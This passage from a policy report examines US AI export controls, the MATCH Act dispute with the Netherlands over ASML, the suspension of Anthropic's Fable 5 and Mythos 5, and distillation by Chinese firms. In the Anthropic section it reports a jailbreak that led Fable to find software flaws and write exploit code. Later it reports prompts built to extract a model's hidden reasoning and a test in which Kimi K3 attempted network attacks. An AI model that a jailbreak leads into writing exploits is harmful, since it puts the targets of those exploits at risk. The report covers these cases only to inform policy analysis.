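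The strongest evidence against the controls is the quality of Chinese models. After four years of restrictions, the best are three to eight months behind the best American ones, although the United States has perhaps 16 times the compute. Critics conclude that scarcity taught Chinese engineers to do more with less. It may have, but more chips would still help them. A laboratory that learns to train a model with half the compute can train a better one if it also has twice the chips. The controls have not kept China far behind, but they may have kept it from catching up.

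Some of the harm to American interests is already visible. In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, says Chinese chipmakers now "have the whole Chinese market". DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips, according to people familiar with the work. If V5 succeeds, other companies will have a reason to use them too. Kyle Chan, now at Brookings, expects the November rule to widen the gap between American and Chinese models in the near term and to make China less vulnerable to such rules later.

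The cost to Nvidia is easy to exaggerate. The $2.4 billion it earned from H200s in China was about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue for the quarter. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can use most of the capacity that would have served China to supply other customers. The loss would matter more if chips became plentiful or if Huawei began to compete abroad. Beijing also caused part of the loss by keeping American chips out. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that export controls helped Nvidia, because an earlier one cut Huawei off from TSMC and left Huawei with "lousy" chips.

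Nobody can say how good Chinese models would be now without the controls, because there is no comparison case in which China could buy chips freely. The controls have also never been fully tested, because Chinese companies could legally buy the A800 and H800 for about a year and the H20 until April 2025, and they rented better chips until November 2026. If Chinese models are only slightly behind, that could mean that compute matters less than people thought, that China had more of it than the rules were meant to allow, or that distillation made up the difference. The data fit all three explanations, and each supports a different policy.

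The rental rule may allow a rough comparison between Chinese companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on foreign data centres, while DeepSeek and Zhipu have been working with Huawei to adapt its chips. If Moonshot and Alibaba fell behind DeepSeek in 2027, that would suggest that access to American chips matters a great deal. However, the companies differ in other ways, and American laboratories are trying to stop distillation at the same time. Chan expects the efforts against distillation to affect updates to existing models first, and the loss of rented chips to do more harm to the large training runs for new models. The timing of any delays might therefore help to separate the two causes.

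## Controls on chipmaking machines and the dispute with the Netherlands

China could replace the AI chips it cannot buy by making its own, but it needs machines that very few companies build. The most important come from ASML, a Dutch company based in Veldhoven. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would extend American law to much of what ASML sells and repairs in China, and the Dutch government is trying to stop the bill.

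### What the machines do

Lithography machines print circuits with light. A factory coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film, and the machine projects a shrunken image of one layer of the circuit onto the film. Other tools then etch that pattern into the wafer and deposit new material, and the factory repeats the cycle dozens of times.

The finest line a machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its optics:

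line width ≈ k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide an angle of light the optics gather. The factor k depends on how well the factory runs the process, and it cannot go below 0.25. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use 193-nanometre light and keep water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light, and the standard model has an aperture of 0.33. If k is 0.3, the DUV machine prints lines about 43 nanometres wide and the EUV machine prints lines about 12 nanometres wide.

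A DUV machine can make "28-nanometre" chips, which go into cars and household electronics. (The names of chip generations no longer match any measurement.) The best AI chips need finer lines, and TSMC uses EUV machines to make Nvidia's. Chinese engineers can make somewhat finer lines with DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times, shifting the pattern slightly each time. SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend AI chips this way. Each extra exposure takes time and has to line up almost perfectly with the last. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites industry estimates that only about 40% of these chips work, compared with the usual 80%, so SMIC would get half as many usable chips from each wafer. An analyst at the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese companies cannot shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have.

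The machines also need constant maintenance. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese factories to calibrate machines and replace parts, including the lasers that produce the light. Some experts think the tools would stop working within a year without this help. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) forecasts a milder effect, with the share of usable chips starting to fall within 12 to 18 months.

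Both forecasts may underestimate the factories' ability to keep running. Most of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's service engineers in China are local hires, and a Chinese chipmaker could offer them more money to keep doing the same job. Parts would be harder to replace, although a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply lasers. ChinaTalk concludes that nobody really knows how this would turn out.

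### How the Netherlands and Japan adopted controls

The Dutch government stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019, under heavy American pressure. The machine contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale directly, so Mike Pompeo, then Secretary of State, raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* by Amuse on X. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

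When the United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022, Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell China comparable equipment. The Biden administration then negotiated with both governments. Since July 2023 Japan has required licences to export 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, including tools for lithography, etching, deposition and cleaning. The Dutch government began requiring licences to export ASML's best DUV immersion machines that September. A year later it also began licensing exports of two slightly older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which the United States had licensed until then.

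These rules had two large gaps. First, Chinese companies were still able to buy many DUV machines. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Second, ASML and Tokyo Electron are still allowed to service equipment in China's advanced factories, although the American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials are not.

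### The MATCH Act step by step

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act in April 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would work like this:

1. Within 60 days, the Commerce and State Departments list the machines that China cannot make well and the Chinese factories that should not get them.
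2. American diplomats immediately start asking allies to match US rules on both lists.
3. After 150 days, officials report whether each ally has done so. They can extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days, for an ally that is taking concrete steps.
4. If an ally has not matched the rules, officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would harm national security.
5. The Commerce Department then has to control that ally's machines itself. It would require licences for servicing the listed factories and refuse them.

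The legal basis for the last step is the foreign direct product rule and similar claims over foreign goods. The bill covers foreign machines with any American content, or with chips presumably made using American technology. That probably includes every advanced machine on the market.

The first U.S. House version of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would include every DUV immersion model in its list of machines. It would also cover the factories of five named Chinese chipmakers: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, the sponsors named whole companies because a chipmaker can buy a tool for an old factory and later move it to an advanced one. In the bill, "servicing" includes repair, calibration, training and remote software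 updates. The bill would exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, BillTrack50 records. The substitute text before the committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), differs from the Senate bill in several ways:

| | Senate bill | House substitute |
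|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | up to 90 days | up to 60 days |
| Licences to sell listed machines | refused | presumption of refusal |
| What triggers US controls on an ally | officials certify that diplomacy has failed and delay is harmful | officials do not certify that all allies have matched US rules |

The last difference could matter most, because the House text imposes American controls automatically unless every ally complies. Under the Senate text, an administration that wanted to spare the Dutch could withhold the certificate by arguing that diplomacy was still making progress. The House text would expire after five years, so it would be less permanent than ChinaTalk suggests when it describes the controls as carved "into stone".

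### Where the bill stands

Supporters want to attach the MATCH Act to the 2027 defence bill. *US House passes defense authorization bill* (Gungor and Guldogan, 2026) reports that the House passed its version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate's. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff) notes that the House version had no comparable limits on chip exports. The act therefore depends on what negotiators from the two houses put in the final text.

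The act's prospects improved in November, when the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive gave Congress a reason to look tough on China. The agreement of 3 December that Eastland reported made its inclusion look likely, but Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, which relays Politico's reporting from 5 December, says that inclusion was still uncertain and that the act needed more support from leaders in both houses. The latest version in that account gives allies 150 days.

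President Trump has not endorsed the act. When European officials complained, the White House answered that the idea came from Congress. The White House has reportedly asked for a narrower bill covering only equipment for advanced chips. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

### The case for the act

The bill's sponsors mainly argue that these machines let China make the AI chips that the United States will not sell it. Representative Maggie Goodlander, a Democrat, presented the bill as part of "winning the AI race against China" in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, published by Representative Baumgartner's office. Senator Pete Ricketts, the lead Republican sponsor, refuses to change the bill to protect European industry because he thinks the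 West is arming a mortal enemy.

They also complain that the rules are unfair, because Dutch and Japanese companies earn money from work that American law forbids their American competitors to do. Moolenaar's investigation found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers sold Chinese state-owned companies $26.2 billion worth of equipment in 2024, up from $9.5 billion in 2022. American companies made some of those sales too, so the total does not show how much business they lost to allies.

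American industry is divided over the bill. In October the National Association of Manufacturers, the National Foreign Trade Council and SEMI, which represents chip-equipment makers, asked Senate leaders to reconsider. They warned that technical definitions written into law go out of date and that rigid rules would hurt cooperation with allies. Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter, adds that the act would leave Trump less freedom to negotiate. For example, the Dutch might offer to immediately stop servicing the best machines at a few important factories in return for keeping case-by-case licences elsewhere. Trump might prefer this to a broader ban that took longer to work, but under the act he could accept it only if it had the same practical effect as the American rules.

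### Why the Dutch and other allies object

The Dutch government mostly objects to the US deciding what Dutch companies may export. According to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026), the foreign ministry maintains that each country sets its own export rules and that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners". The ministry prefers to judge exports case by case. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said, "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven." *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said on a visit to Beijing on 25 November that the Dutch focus was on making sure the bill did not pass. The lower house of the Dutch parliament also opposes the bill.

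This position is stronger than simply defending ASML's profits, because the Netherlands has already accepted costly controls that it negotiated. But the principle does not settle whether the present Dutch rules are strict enough, since a DUV machine could help SMIC make AI chips for the Chinese army regardless of which government licensed it.

Other European governments support the Dutch. After EU trade ministers met in Brussels, the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on controls and not have them imposed, though he had reportedly urged the ministers to keep their criticism discreet. tv3.lt's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją* reports that the French minister, Nicolas Forissier, warned that the EU would respond if companies like ASML suffered. Germany has a direct interest because the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with optics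 and lasers. The EU also wants to protect last year's trade deal with Trump, which the United States has not yet fully carried out. The Commission runs the EU's trade policy, but national governments decide on export licences, so the Commission cannot offer the United States a single European system of controls.

Japan has been quieter. Its officials and companies worry about how much the act would cover but hope that lobbying will remove the harshest parts. Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could lose sales, and Tokyo Electron depends on China even more than ASML does.

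China has called the proposal "technological terrorism". It could respond by limiting exports of critical raw materials, as it has done before, or by punishing companies directly. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), Chinese decrees from this year impose heavy penalties on foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions. ASML could therefore be breaking Chinese law if it obeyed an American ban on servicing.

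### How much ASML could lose

Reports give China's share of ASML's sales in 2025 as either 33% or 29.1%. The 33% is probably its share of machine sales alone, and the 29.1% its share of all sales, including servicing. ASML's total revenue was €32.7 billion, so 29.1% comes to about €9.5 billion. China's share fell to 19% in the first nine months of 2026, and ASML expects about 20% for the whole year.

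Estimates of the loss differ much more:

| Estimate | What it seems to cover |
|---|---|
| $1 billion to $1.5 billion | servicing in China |
| 10% of revenue in 2028 (JPMorgan) | the proposed controls as a whole |
| 14% to 15% of revenue (ASML's finance chief) | a full ban on servicing |
| up to $9 billion | all sales to China |

Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, expected revenue to fall by 14% to 15% and operating income by 16% to 17%. At 2025 revenue, the lost sales would be €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion, more than three times the highest servicing estimate in the first row. Dassen probably included machines that Chinese customers would stop buying if nobody could service them.

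The $9 billion is an upper limit, because the act would not cover every machine or customer. JPMorgan's 10% is a reasonable middle estimate. A loss of that size would hurt ASML, but the company would survive it. It has already absorbed a drop of about nine percentage points in China's share of its sales within a year.

### Would a ban speed up Chinese toolmaking?

Dassen argues that the act would make China develop its own machines faster. Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Those years included several rounds of controls, so the figures fit Dassen's argument. They also fit Moolenaar's reply that Beijing will build its own industry and push ASML out whatever the West does. Chinese factories were switching to local tools even while they could still buy most foreign ones.

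The effect of a ban probably depends on the kind of tool. Chinese etching and deposition machines are at or near the level that advanced chips require, so banning sales of foreign ones would mainly give Chinese toolmakers more customers. Chinese lithography is much further behind, and money alone will not quickly produce a rival to ASML. The House bill has dropped a ban on selling one type of etching tool anywhere in China but kept the DUV ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

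A pseudonymous lithography specialist told Hindustan Times that if ASML's servicing ended, the work would probably go to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to build lithography machines. The company could then hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and learn from their data. ASML would also have less money for the research that keeps it ahead.

The case for the act is weaker for people who expect AGI soon, because its controls would take time to affect Chinese chipmakers. CXMT and YMTC have reportedly stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on sales would have little effect on them before 2029. A servicing ban would work sooner. If the act passed this month, American controls would start five to eight months later under the Senate's deadlines. Output might take another 12 to 18 months to suffer, which would put the effect on Chinese factories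 between mid-2028 and early 2029. That is too late for anyone who fears a crisis in 2027, but within the period up to 2030 that Amodei considers critical.

The act would also affect products that have little to do with AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips and could not expand that production without new DUV machines. Older memory chips would also become scarcer when prices are already soaring. The narrower bill that the White House reportedly wants would avoid much of this harm, but chipmakers could then move machines from old factories to advanced ones, as the sponsors fear.

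### The charge of a double standard

European critics argue that Washington makes exceptions for American companies while giving its allies ultimatums. They point out that it wants to stop ASML's sales to China but has licensed Nvidia to sell the H200 there in return for a share of the revenue.

One reason to treat machines more strictly than chips is that a chip gives China a fixed amount of computing power, while a lithography machine can print chips for many years. A government could therefore sell chips to keep China dependent and withhold the machines that would end that dependence. White House officials used the dependence argument to support selling China the H200 chip.

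But anyone who thinks Chinese AI is an urgent danger should worry more about the chips than about the machines, because chips are useful as soon as they arrive. On that view, the critics are right that the administration's policy is inconsistent. The criticism is less fair to Congress, where many supporters of the MATCH Act also want to ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The current rules on servicing favour ASML over its American competitors.

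### Could the EU block the law?

The EU could in principle use its Blocking Statute against the MATCH Act. This 1996 regulation forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws that extend to the EU. Its annex currently lists American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. If the Commission added the MATCH Act, and neither the member states nor the European Parliament objected, ASML could not obey the act without the Commission's permission. European courts would refuse to enforce American penalties under the act, and companies that suffered losses because of it could sue for damages in Europe.

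The statute has protected few companies. In 2018 the EU extended it to cover the sanctions that Trump had restored against Iran, but many large European companies left Iran anyway because the American market mattered more to them. A company can also say that it left a market for commercial reasons, which is hard to disprove. ASML would be in a weaker position than those companies because it needs American parts to build its machines. The US government could fine it, seize its American assets or cut off those parts.

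Listing the act would therefore be more useful as a threat during negotiations than as a way to protect ASML. A stronger threat would be to limit what ASML sells to the United States. Intel designed its next manufacturing process around ASML's most advanced EUV machines, and no other company makes them. Peter Wennink, a former head of ASML, has criticised Europe for making too little use of this position. But ASML would lose some of its best customers, and the limits could start a trade war that Brussels has worked hard to avoid.

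The Dutch are relying on persuasion for now. Sjoerdsma has said that if the act passes, his government will ask the Trump administration not to enforce it. The administration could grant that request much more easily under the Senate's text than under the House's.

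## Controls on access to AI models

A Chinese company that cannot buy enough chips, or the machines to make them, can still benefit from American AI. It can steal a model's weights, use the model over the internet, or train its own model on the American model's answers. Since January 2025, the US government has acted against all three. Cutting off access to a model takes hours, whereas controls on chipmaking machines take years to have much effect. But it is hard to cut off China without also cutting off allies and Americans.

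### The rule on model weights

The Framework for AI Diffusion, the January 2025 rule that set national quotas for chips, also put model weights under American export control for the first time. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the rule covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule did not cover open-weight models, so a company could publish a model's weights for anyone in the world to download, but might need a licence to send the secret weights of a similar model to its own data centre abroad.

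The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, describe the rule as rescinded, while *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes a policy of not enforcing it. In practice, companies did not need licences for their weights.

Even with enforcement, the rule would have left large gaps. It applied to companies that wanted to send weights abroad but not to spies who stole them, and a foreign customer can use a model without receiving its weights. Chatham House, a London think tank, proposed in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) that access to running models be controlled as well, because it expected developers to get round any single control. Two months later the Commerce Department imposed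 such a control on one American company.

### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it to find and repair software flaws. Three days later Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

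Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that he threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS can use to privately tell a single company that it needs a licence without first publishing a new rule.

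The order covered customers in Britain, Canadians working in New York and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. Some businesses that had built the models into their daily operations had to stop in the middle of tasks. Anthropic's older models stayed available. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed the order was a misunderstanding.

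Lutnick's order covered foreign employees through the deemed export rule. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology controls in the Biden administration, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that officials in that administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from the rule because they worried about the effect on American business. The order barred foreign staff at Anthropic from using a model they might have helped to build. Mayer Brown warned that, on a broad reading, other AI companies could need licences for foreign employees who develop or maintain their systems.

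Lutnick did not explain what the danger was. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that these models could also do them. If so, the order denied foreigners a capability that a Chinese model already had. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and its comparison covered only the examples in Amazon's report.

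The government may have had other motives. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That would explain the choice of export controls better than a jailbreak does, but the report relies on a single source. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) attributes the order to Anthropic releasing Fable without the voluntary testing in Trump's executive order of 2 June. Anthropic replies that the US government had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release. Both may be right, since agencies had not yet set up the formal testing scheme.

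### Doubtful legal grounds and a quick retreat

Lutnick relied on two powers. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mayer Brown doubts that these powers extend that far. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they did not receive the underlying technology or code. Congress was also still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had this authority. A rule about Chinese and Russian spies is also an odd basis for a licence requirement that applied to all foreigners worldwide.

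A company that used Fable and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask whether other public models had the same abilities and whether the department had followed the consultation process in the 2018 export control law (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Even a routine licence application can go to three other departments. But according to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to.

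The order had been lifted by then. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a group of trusted American organisations to use Mythos again, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day, after an absence of almost three weeks.

To get US restrictions on its advanced models lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Sobhan (2026) notes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI, meanwhile, limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at Washington's request.

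Legally the order restricted foreigners, but in practice it worked as a safeguard because it took a possibly dangerous model away from Americans too. It shows that the government can stop a release within a day, but it is a poor example of how to do so because companies still do not know what would trigger another order. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law with clear and public criteria. McGuire also pointed out that the policy was inconsistent, since Canadians could not use the model while loopholes still let China obtain the chips to build its own.

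### Fear of an American "kill switch"

Allied governments learned from the episode that they could lose an important technology overnight without having done anything wrong. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear like this. Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said the United States had "a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies" and was willing to use it.

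On 16 July Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent American diplomats a cable with arguments against such talk. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of American tech*, quotes from it. Rubio denied there was any "magic button" and argued that a narrow pause or a 30-day test before release was not a kill switch. He also told diplomats to present rival national AI projects as a waste of money, and to use the line "They build it. It's yours." to promote American companies that build data centres abroad.

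Rubio is right about a 30-day test, which delays a new model but does not take away one that people already use. The June order was not such a test, though, and the cable did not mention it. The sales pitch also does not address the complaint, because a country can own a data centre outright and still depend on Washington if the model that runs there is a closed American one. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations sympathised with the safety concerns behind the order, but thought Trump's use of tariffs and sanctions against friends made the pitch hard to believe.

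Woodward and Rogoyski examine how dependent countries could respond, and argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence, because attackers will use such models whether or not defenders can. Almost no one can build an equivalent. The cost of training the leading models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, so matching the leaders three years from now would cost 8 to 43 times as much as it does today. The United States and China also control about 90% of the computing power for this work.

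They recommend combining cheaper measures. Governments could negotiate guaranteed access, run models on computers they control, keep open-weight models in reserve, and share facilities with neighbours. Governments should also train specialists and fix the ordinary security weaknesses that most successful attacks still exploit.

Guarantees are the weakest part of this plan, as Woodward and Rogoyski's own example of GPS shows. The United States once kept the ability to deny GPS signals to others in a crisis. Decades of alliance did not reassure Europe, which paid for its own system, Galileo. Europe cannot solve the AI problem with one large purchase, however, because a frontier model falls behind within months, whereas a navigation satellite works for many years.

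### What distillation transfers

Access also matters because customers can use the answers of one model (the "teacher") to train another (the "student"), a practice called distillation. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, gives an example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve one of Alibaba's models without having to pay for any answer more than once.

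Distillation can pass on particular skills, such as planning a programming task, but it does not transfer the teacher's weights or its full range of abilities, and the student's makers still need chips to train and run it. A developer at the AI company Zyphra argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that copied answers now mainly give a model a head start, which saves time and money. In the developer's view, copying cannot replace reinforcement learning, the later and most demanding stage, which produces larger gains. In that stage, a model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check and learns from its successes.

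Epoch AI adds that such a technique changes the competition only if it helps laboratories with little compute more than those with a lot. If both gain equally, the laboratories with more compute keep their advantage.

Stopping distillation without harming ordinary customers is hard. A bank testing a customer service system may send a model a hundred thousand questions in a week, and so may a rival collecting training data. They differ in what they do with the answers, which the provider cannot see. The technology newsletter Latent Space likewise notes that traffic does not easily reveal whether a customer intends to train a model on the answers. Skills can also pass through several models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, observes that developers increasingly use open-weight models as teachers, so a student model can pick up skills that began in Claude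 or GPT without the student's developers contacting an American company.

### The accusation against six Chinese companies

American companies had complained about distillation for some time before the US government took up the issue. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accusations in February 2026, and the White House followed in April with a memo about "industrial-scale" campaigns. The State Department then told its diplomats to warn other governments, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026).

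On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named six companies in a joint advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the main claims:

| Company | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 |
| Moonshot | millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025 |
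| Alibaba | distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 |
| MiniMax | extracting reasoning and training data, and trying to manipulate Claude Code |
| StepFun | copying reasoning and coding skills in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies say the companies used fraudulent accounts and a grey market of resellers to hide who was asking. They also describe prompts designed to make a model reveal reasoning that its provider meant to keep hidden. Such prompts are better evidence of copying than the number of questions, because an honest customer has little reason to use them. The agencies say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but they do not claim that Beijing ordered them.

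One of their recommendations is that providers secretly give slightly altered answers to suspected copiers. A legitimate customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless the next day. In remarks translated in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and accused Washington of a double standard because American companies distil Chinese models. It also objected to American companies' terms of use, which exclude whole regions, and threatened countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese firms.

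The ministry is right that the technique is common and not in itself illegal. American companies also learn from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's essay, cites a Western laboratory that had a legal way to learn from Moonshot's Kimi. But the charge of a double standard leaves out that Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for others to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors. The ministry's position is also inconsistent if reports from July are correct that it was considering tougher criminal penalties for people who distil Chinese models.

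Chinese officials had been more flexible in private. In talks in Chengdu in July, they told American officials they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property, though they promised nothing specific. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use from organised copying.

### How much of China's progress comes from copying?

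The three agencies call distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy, and one American official told Reuters that it was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The effect of distillation probably differs between companies. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert looked at figures from Anthropic, which had counted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude by MiniMax and 3.4 million by Moonshot. He thought DeepSeek's much smaller use of Claude would have a negligible effect on its next model. But he was judging only what Anthropic had detected, and the agencies say DeepSeek also copied from Google, OpenAI and xAI.

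The Reuters documents show that the practice is widespread in China but are weaker evidence about frontier models. Many of the examples involve older American models and small Chinese ones for business use. These examples fit Beijing's aim of spreading cheap AI through industry at least as well as they fit a plan to catch up with Anthropic.

If copying explains little of China's progress, efforts to block it would mostly inconvenience customers. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has threatened sanctions over distillation that amounts to theft. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) quotes him as saying in September that because the Chinese distil American models "they can never get ahead of us". That is true of a company that only copies, but one that copies to save money and spends the savings on its own research could still get ahead.

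### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Anthropic could switch Fable off, and later add a filter, because every request passed through computers it controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that power, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model, leave out the filters, and share copies. A government can order the developer to take down the original file, but it cannot find every copy.

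An open model can also improve after release. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) compared open models with versions that other developers had trained further. The best of these versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals, most clearly among small models. A safety test on the day of release may therefore underestimate what people will later be able to do with the same weights.

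In the joint British and American test in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times with their safeguards off. In another test, Kimi K3 failed all 41 attempts at the most serious kind of attack. But its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights within days of the results.

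Published weights also limit what export controls can achieve. Graylin and Rosenwasser, two American policy analysts, argue that the United States cannot stop frontier AI from spreading this way. They are probably right about abilities that open models already have. Controls on a closed model can still delay the spread of its abilities while it is ahead of every open model, which is several months by most estimates.

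### American companies that use Chinese models

Washington cannot withdraw Chinese models, but it can limit who uses them in the United States. FDD says Chinese open models have become steadily more popular there because they cost less. By July, Microsoft was reportedly considering a version of DeepSeek hosted in the United States as an alternative to its other AI products. Jin and colleagues point out that companies can also adapt open models to specialised tasks.

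The security risk of a Chinese model depends on how a company uses it. Running the model on American machines does not in itself send data to China, but the model could contain hidden flaws or follow malicious instructions too readily. *Red Lines* proposes measures short of a ban, such as security standards for the cloud companies that host these models, warnings from CISA, and a classified programme to attack Chinese systems to find their weaknesses. Such tests would help a hospital or a bank decide which models to avoid, whereas a ban based only on nationality would treat safe and dangerous models alike.

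Nobody knows exactly how widely American companies use Chinese models. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at these companies often mention Chinese models in their papers, but American patents rarely do. They suspect that lawyers and procurement rules discourage companies from admitting that they use the models. Patents also take longer to appear than papers, which could explain part of the difference.

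American restrictions may have encouraged the growth of these models. Jin and colleagues counted how often developers made their own copies of open AI software projects around major American policy decisions. The weekly number rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and 0.012 among Americans, a difference of about one extra copy per project every eight weeks. This fits the idea that Chinese developers turn to open software when they fear losing access to American technology, but doesn't prove it, because Beijing was also promoting open source at the time.

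The June order gave customers elsewhere a similar motive. *Mythos Danger False Alarm*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, argues that open models appeal to foreign buyers because no country can suddenly ban their use.

### China considers its own controls

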